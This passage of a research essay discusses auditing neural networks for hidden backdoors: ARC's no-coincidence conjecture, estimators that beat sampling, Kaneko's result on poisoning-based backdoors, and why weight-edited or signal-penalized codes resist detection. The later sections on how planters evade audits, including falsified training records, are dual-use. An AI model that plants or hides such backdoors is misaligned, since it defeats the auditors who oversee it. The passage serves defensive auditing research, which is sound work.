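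Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. A coincidence is surprising only if a random network gives nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. They showed that wide, deep random networks do this only if the neurons' activation function is non-linear and averages zero when its inputs follow a standard bell curve. ReLU doesn't average zero, so its outputs for different inputs become more alike with depth, but subtracting about 0.4 from it fixes this. They don't say whether they expect the conjecture to be true, but they argue that if it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

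Even a proof that an explanation exists wouldn't guarantee that an auditor could find it. The explanations also don't have to be readable by people, because the Alignment Research Center wants them mainly as input for other programs, such as one that estimates how often a network will do something dangerous. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) treats the existence of explanations as very likely, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding that behaviour by gradient descent. The claim that an auditor can find whatever training finds depends on something like this being true.

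Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* introduced the principle that calculations from a network's weights can estimate its average output at least as well as running it on random inputs. So far, the evidence for this principle comes from random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports such calculations for random ReLU networks with four hidden layers. For the same amount of computation, they were sometimes more than 100 times as accurate as sampling, and their advantage grew as the outputs became rarer. An auditor cares about rare outputs because a sample of emails may not include a single inspector.

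The center had also hoped that such calculations could always strictly beat sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model disproved this with a counterexample. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which only requires matching sampling, or the no-coincidence conjecture. A trained network is a harder case than a random one because training adds structure that the calculation must account for.

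### Can an auditor find whatever training finds?

Gradient descent is a search with a limited budget, so an auditor with a similar budget might be able to find whatever gradient descent found. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a version of this claim for attackers who work through the training data. The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples.

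The proof uses the attacker's own training method. If training on 5,000 labelled examples produces a network that follows the rule, an auditor with 5,000 examples of their own can train a network the same way and learn the rule by checking when its backdoor fires. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

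But the auditor needs examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and an auditor who has never thought of inspectors doesn't have them. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem, which an attacker can make harder by making triggers rare. The guarantee also covers only the kind of inputs used in training. The auditor ends up with a second network that follows the rule, but that doesn't show which units of the first network carry the rule.

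Finding the units means comparing the two searches more carefully. Training runs are far larger than audits, but this matters less than one might expect. Suppose the auditor knows *H* and tests every group among 286,000 neurons, at 100 simple operations per group:

| Units in the group | Groups | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 4 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

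A budget of 10²⁵ operations, on the scale of a large training run, is enough for groups of four, and a thousandth of that is enough for groups of three.

A more serious difficulty is that training didn't have to search this list, because any group of units would have worked. But the weights record which group is used, and if the reader's output affects the replies, the auditor can also avoid the search by changing one unit at a time and checking whether the replies change.

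Training may also have reached the code by easy steps that can't be seen in the finished network. If a code of order five among 1,000 units grew one unit at a time, as in the staircase functions, each step involved only about 1,000 candidates, or 5,000 in all. An auditor who has only the finished network must consider 8 × 10¹² possible groups. Checkpoints saved between the steps would let the auditor follow the same path, but copies from only the beginning and end of training would not. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes watching training for this kind of reason, recording each new structure as it enters the weights. It also warns that nobody yet has a good way to describe such structures.

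The loss partly makes up for the auditor's lack of a target. If gradient descent built a code because it lowered the loss, then breaking the code should raise the loss on the examples where it helped. An auditor can look for those examples without knowing what they have in common, but needs the training data to do so, so an outside auditor without the data can't use this method. The loss also provides little evidence about what the network will do in situations that never came up in training. Christiano and colleagues point out a related weakness in relearning the function, as in the backdoor game. If ordinary training produced the unwanted behaviour, a similar learning process may produce it again in the copy.

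### How the origin of a code changes the answer

The claim is strongest for codes that ordinary training produces, because they probably have low order and the auditor can use the same data, loss and checkpoints that produced them. The low order has a theoretical exception. Kumar and colleagues note that the usual hardness proofs don't cover gradient descent on very small batches, which can in principle imitate any efficient method of learning from examples. But the auditor can use those methods too.

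If a developer has penalized visible signals, repeating the developer's test is almost useless, and the auditor needs tests that nobody has trained against. A checkpoint from before the penalty could be even more useful. In the shop's case, the old network still has its "inspectors" unit, so the auditor can run both versions on the same emails and use that unit's activations as labels for *H*. Those labels let the auditor use every method that requires knowing what to look for.

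For planted codes, the answer depends on how the planter inserted them. Kaneko's result covers rules that enter only through the labels of the training data. Neither that result nor any argument based on what training can find covers someone who edits the weights directly. As Furman and colleagues stress, networks can efficiently compute some functions that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time. A planter can write such a function into the weights without training.

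An accurate record of how the network was made could still expose the code. Christiano and colleagues note that even in the case where they find detection infeasible, it would be easy for a defender who had the secret used to build the function. Whoever planted the code would have good reason to withhold or falsify that record, so the auditor would need to have supervised the training or be able to repeat it from trusted data.

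If a defender can't find a backdoor, it may still be possible to remove it. Christiano and colleagues describe work by Goldwasser and others in which the defender removes the backdoor by modifying the suspect network, provided the network meets certain smoothness conditions.
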